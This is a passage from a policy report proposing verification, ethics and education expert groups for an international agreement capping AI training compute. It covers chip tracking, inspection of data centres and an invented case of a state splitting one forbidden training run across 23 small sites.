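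| ISO/IEC: AI working groups | Committee SC 42 | Experts nominated by national bodies | Consensus, then 75% of national votes | Standards | National bodies | Mostly permanent |

The most useful groups, such as the ozone committee, had someone waiting for their answer. Whether governments could edit that answer mattered less. Linking subjects did more harm than government editing, as in the biological weapons talks. The seismologists and the safety institutes also ran tests that found mistakes discussion had missed.

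The proposed design below applies these lessons, though no government has put it forward. It assumes an agreement with a conference of all parties, an executive council and a secretariat that employs inspectors. The numerical limits come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Parties would also have to declare any cluster of chips with more speed or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

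| | Verification group | Ethics group | Education group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Members | Chip and data centre engineers, security specialists, former arms inspectors | Lawyers, ethicists, AI researchers, staff representatives | Teachers, regulators, inspectors, translators |
| Who chooses them | Director-general, from parties' nominations | Conference of the parties | Director-general |
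| Decision rule | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds | Majority | Majority |
| Yearly cycle | Questions in January, exercise in April, report in July, reply in September | Opinions within 45 days of a request; guidelines revised each July | Review of declaration errors in January, new courses in April, results in December |
| Measure of success | Share of planted violations that inspectors find, and number of false alarms | Share of opinions that change a decision or receive a reasoned reply | Errors in declarations by trained and untrained officials |

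All members would serve in a personal capacity and publicly declare their interests, and each group would publish dissenting views. Each group would have its own budget line, so that a dispute over one group could not stop the others.

### What there is to check

Verification has to establish where the chips are, which data centres hold them, what training they do and how people use the finished models.

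New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow each one to a declared site.

Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

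A chip could also help prove its location. Servers at known places would send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think regulators could introduce this method within about a year, though it reveals little about chips still in a warehouse. They also suggest asking owners, at short notice, to send back a randomly chosen chip. An owner who had smuggled it abroad would struggle to comply.

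Whether a data centre can be found depends mainly on its size. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment visible in satellite images. In one test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, even a site with 100,000 chips might not be found, although hiding it would be difficult.

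At a declared data centre, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. In the most promising method, the operator records every job and inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. They then add up the chip-hours to see whether the unexplained ones would be enough for a forbidden run.

If the centre has 10,000 H100s, it has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. According to the superintelligence draft's figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly 280,000 chip-hours, or just under 4% of the centre's monthly total. An operator could therefore account for 95% of the chips' time and still have enough left for a forbidden run.

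Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. But they designed the system for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, whereas a thousand H100s would reach the draft's limit in about 12 days. The verification group should therefore tell the council which limits inspectors could enforce before the council adopts one.

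How people use a finished model is probably the hardest thing to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors would have to know about every running copy. They suggest keeping the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, inside a secure and closely monitored data centre. Inspectors who wanted to test a model would also need proof that it was the one in use. Some chips can run code that both sides have approved without showing either side the other's secrets. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that this feature did not yet work across the large groups of chips used for the most advanced models.

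Ansari rated 20 methods that rely on controlling hardware and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. Inspectors can already visit sites and study trade data and electricity use. Tamper-resistant counters inside chips might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. If they are right, the first inspection procedures would depend more on people than on special chips, and governments would have to accept more foreign inspectors.

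### What the verification group would produce

The group would first write the declaration form. Under the draft agreement, parties have 120 days to register their large clusters, and must update the register at least every 90 days. The register covers the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. The group should add the owner, the maintenance company and the total number of chips that each owner keeps in clusters too small to declare. Without that total, the register could have a gap like the one unreported stocks leave in the ozone treaty.

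Inspection procedures would come next, and a recent criminal case shows what they should include. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with makers' labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already been shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who meets them, make sure the machines work and check the labels for tampering. The group could also require inspectors to choose which racks to examine.

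A third output would be a yearly exercise in which a volunteer company hides a harmless training run and inspectors from rival states have several weeks to find it. The organisers would also include innocent sites that looked suspicious, to test how often the inspectors made false accusations. The group would judge its success by the results. The American and Chinese members should lead the exercise jointly, as pairs of scientists from the two Cold War alliances led some of the seismologists' study groups.

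Finally, the group would keep a list of unsolved problems, each with a test that would count as solving it. The list might begin with these:

- finding a hidden site with 1,000 chips
- recognising training that an operator has disguised as other work
- building a computing centre that rival states trust with each other's code
- limiting the connections between chips so that they can run models but not train them

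Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes building trust by recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, using no processor that both sides must trust. Inspectors would still have to check this raw evidence against the declared work.

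The group should publish a list of the problems but leave out the details of how to exploit them. Each January, the director-general would use the list to decide which problems to fund.

Inspection should stay with the secretariat, partly because an engineer employed by one AI company should not walk through a competitor's data centre. The inspectors would apply the verification group's procedures and send it anonymous accounts of what went wrong. The group could also criticise inspections more easily because its members would not have carried them out.

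### The ethics group

UNESCO and the Council of Europe already have methods for assessing the effects of AI systems. An agreement's ethics group should instead assess the agreement's own measures, such as inspections and exemptions, because these can also do harm.

Suppose, for example, that several hospitals ask the director-general for an exemption to train a medical model above the limit. The ethics group would first establish who would benefit and whether a smaller model would be enough. It would then ask what else the model could do, who would bear the risk and when the exemption should end. The verification group would supply the technical facts, and the ethics group would publish its opinion before the director-general decided. Because the ethics group would often be judging the director-general's plans, the conference should elect its members. Elections of experts can become political,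 but letting the director-general choose the members would be a greater threat to the group's independence.

The ethics group's most important work would probably concern how people are monitored. The draft proposes enforcing limits on research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside some organisations. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The group would have to advise which of these people should be monitored and whether, for example, a student who attended one conference should have to report a change of job.

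Inspectors might also want to read training data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing the data and methods used in monitored training runs for signs of forbidden improvements. Such a review would reveal nothing about training at a secret site, and the data could contain medical records or private messages. The ethics group could approve automated searches and set strict conditions for anyone to read the data itself. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing, using methods that protect confidential information and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors, which will probably be proposed for the interviews.

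Guidelines for researchers should cover situations they are likely to meet. For example, someone might accidentally discover a way to train a model with half the computing power, which the draft could class as forbidden research. The guidelines should state whom to inform, what not to publish and how soon to expect an answer. They should also protect the person's job, because otherwise sensible people will keep quiet. AI researchers could write the first version without governments, as chemists did with the Hague guidelines. The text should be short and put the most important duties first.

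A majority vote suits this group, because a consensus rule would either prevent it from giving advice or make the advice too bland to be useful. The council would have to answer each opinion in writing but could not edit it, much as UNESCO's committee of governments comments separately on its experts' advice. The group should count the decisions its opinions changed as well as the replies it received, because the council could reply politely without acting on the advice.

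### The education group

The education group should first train the officials who fill in the declarations. Suppose a university owns 50 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Their combined speed equals that of 15.8 H100s, just under the limit of 16, but their combined memory is 4,000 gigabytes, more than three times the limit of 1,280. The university must therefore declare them, but an official who checked only the speed would leave them out.

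The first course would have to be ready before the agreement entered into force, because the first registers would be due 120 days later. If more officials applied than the course could take, the group could choose the first class by lottery. It could then compare the errors in that class's declarations with the errors in declarations by officials still waiting. The comparison would cost almost nothing and provide the kind of evidence that the chemical weapons body's courses lack.

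Inspectors would need practical training. The secretariat could build a small mock data centre with dummy servers, altered labels and an actor who claims to be from a law firm. Trainees would pass if they found the fakes and did not report genuine parts of the site as fake. The verification group would write the procedures and design the fakes, and the education group would find out why trainees missed any of them.

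Some governments have no one who could tell an AI chip from an ordinary graphics card. The secretariat could keep a pool of about 30 specialists and lend one to such a government to help with its first declaration. The specialist would learn where the country kept its chips, so the secretariat should employ the specialists directly, under the same confidentiality rules as inspectors. Many governments would reasonably refuse an adviser sent by a large neighbour, even if that might be cheaper.

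The education group could write a short module on the agreement for universities to add to existing engineering courses. It should leave general lessons on AI to UNESCO and education ministries. The regular budget should fund the courses for officials and inspectors, and donations could fund the rest.

### An invented case: one training run at 23 sites

The country and events in this case are invented. The technical figures come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which models how a developer could avoid limits on computing by spreading the work across many places.

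Suppose Arvenia, a party to the agreement, secretly wants to train a model that the agreement forbids. It puts 16 H100s at each of 23 sites, including offices, warehouses and a college, so that no single site is large enough to have to be declared. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a few steps, then sends a compressed summary of the changes to the other sites over a fast internet connection. The sites average the changes and continue training.

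This wastes nearly half of the computing, but in about two years the sites do as much useful work as a single data centre would with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit. The hardware costs $18.6 million. Limited memory keeps the model smaller than ideal, so it performs about as well as one from a well-planned run of 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still over the limit. Rahman extrapolates from much smaller experiments, so the exact figures are uncertain.

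The superintelligence draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so Arvenia has no legal loophole and should have declared all 368. Someone still has to prove that the sites work together. Each site uses about 16 kilowatts, far too little for satellites or electricity companies to detect.

A customs official in the exporting country finds the first clue. The education group's course taught officials to add up small sales, and this one notices that several new companies with the same address have bought 368 chips in total. The official's government tells the secretariat, which finds none of the chips in Arvenia's register. This is suspicious, but small separate clusters are legal.

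The director-general asks the verification group what evidence would distinguish 23 independent sites from a single training run divided among them. The director-general does not name Arvenia, partly because some of the information came from an intelligence agency that will not share it with 20 outside experts. Secrecy could first cause trouble here, because the group might give a sound answer to a question that leaves out an important fact.

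Two weeks later, the group recommends looking for shared maintenance staff, matching software and copies of the same model. It also recommends that inspectors visit many sites at once, because training with newer methods can continue after losing some sites, and a single visit would warn staff at the others. The group does not say whether Arvenia has broken the agreement.

Meanwhile, the secretariat wants to obtain customers' traffic records from internet companies and interview 40 engineers, so it asks the ethics group for an urgent opinion. The group rejects the request for traffic records because they would expose thousands of uninvolved customers. Rahman also considers such monitoring very ineffective, since the traffic is encrypted and easy to disguise. The group accepts the interviews if they are voluntary, a lawyer is present and nobody uses a lie detector. One engineer then reports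 installing identical software at six sites.

The exporting country formally asks Arvenia for an explanation. Under the draft's timetable, Arvenia has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to explain. It replies that the sites belong to separate businesses and that their software is a trade secret.

The exporting country then asks the council for a challenge inspection. Under the draft, every council member must agree, so one ally of Arvenia could block the inspection. Under the chemical weapons rule, it would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted against it. The verification group has no vote, but it would advise the council on what inspectors could expect to find.

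If the council agrees, Arvenia must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the sites, but this would not stop an operator from deleting the model. The draft also allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If each site counted separately, inspectors could not visit all 23 without a further unanimous decision. Counting a suspected network as one inspection would be better.

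Suppose the inspectors find pieces of the same model at nine sites. They report to the council, which decides whether Arvenia has broken the agreement. The council can then require Arvenia to give up the chips or call for sanctions, again only if no member objects. Afterwards, the verification group would revise its procedures and the education group would add the case to its course. If the council never approved an inspection, Arvenia would keep its model, though the groups could still learn from the failure.

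The verification group might also recommend a lower limit for undeclared clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that this would make tracking chips more difficult and intrusive, so the ethics group should comment before the council decides. A lower limit would not make every training run split across sites suspicious. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several locations. It also describes decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips without a central coordinator. If such volunteers had owned the 23 sites, the council might have had no government to accuse.

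### Should there be three groups?

Verification is the most urgent of the three subjects. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous models need less computing, and some technical remedies could take eight years to become widespread. Delaying a university module would do much less damage. Verification should therefore get a larger budget and more meeting time than ethics or education. Some education and ethics work is also urgent, because inspectors need training before their first visit and the council needs advice on interviewing researchers before the interviews begin.

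UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the World AI Cooperation Organisation could also do some of the work, and new groups that duplicated it would waste money. However, none of the three has a role in inspections. An outside ethics committee that could not see a confidential procedure would have to judge it from a summary written by the people who wanted to use it. The agreement's own groups should do the work that requires confidential information, and outside organisations can do most of the rest.

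Boundaries between groups are a more serious problem. A rule on how long inspectors may keep a company's data involves security, privacy and training. Three groups might each cover part of it, or each assume that another group had, as can happen on the climate panel. Open drafts and shared members would help, but they would also mean more meetings for people with other jobs.

One technical body with temporary task groups would avoid many of these boundaries. It could have about 20 permanent members and, like the ozone treaty's technology panel, bring in other people for a single question. To decide how long to keep inspection data, for example, it could appoint a security engineer, a privacy lawyer, an inspector and a trainer, who would have to agree on one draft rule. The task group would then close, so it could not invent work to justify its existence.

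The weakness of this arrangement is that engineers would choose most of the questions. They might ask the lawyer how to make a monitoring method acceptable when they should be asking whether to use it at all. A small ethics panel should therefore remain separate, with the right to take up questions on its own initiative. Education does not need the same independence, so the secretariat could run the courses and outside teachers could review the results once a year.

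A new agreement with few members and little money would probably work better with one technical body, a small ethics panel and a training office than with three full groups. The case for a separate education group would be stronger if many countries without AI specialists joined, because they would be the main users of the courses but would have little say over what a training office run by the secretariat taught.
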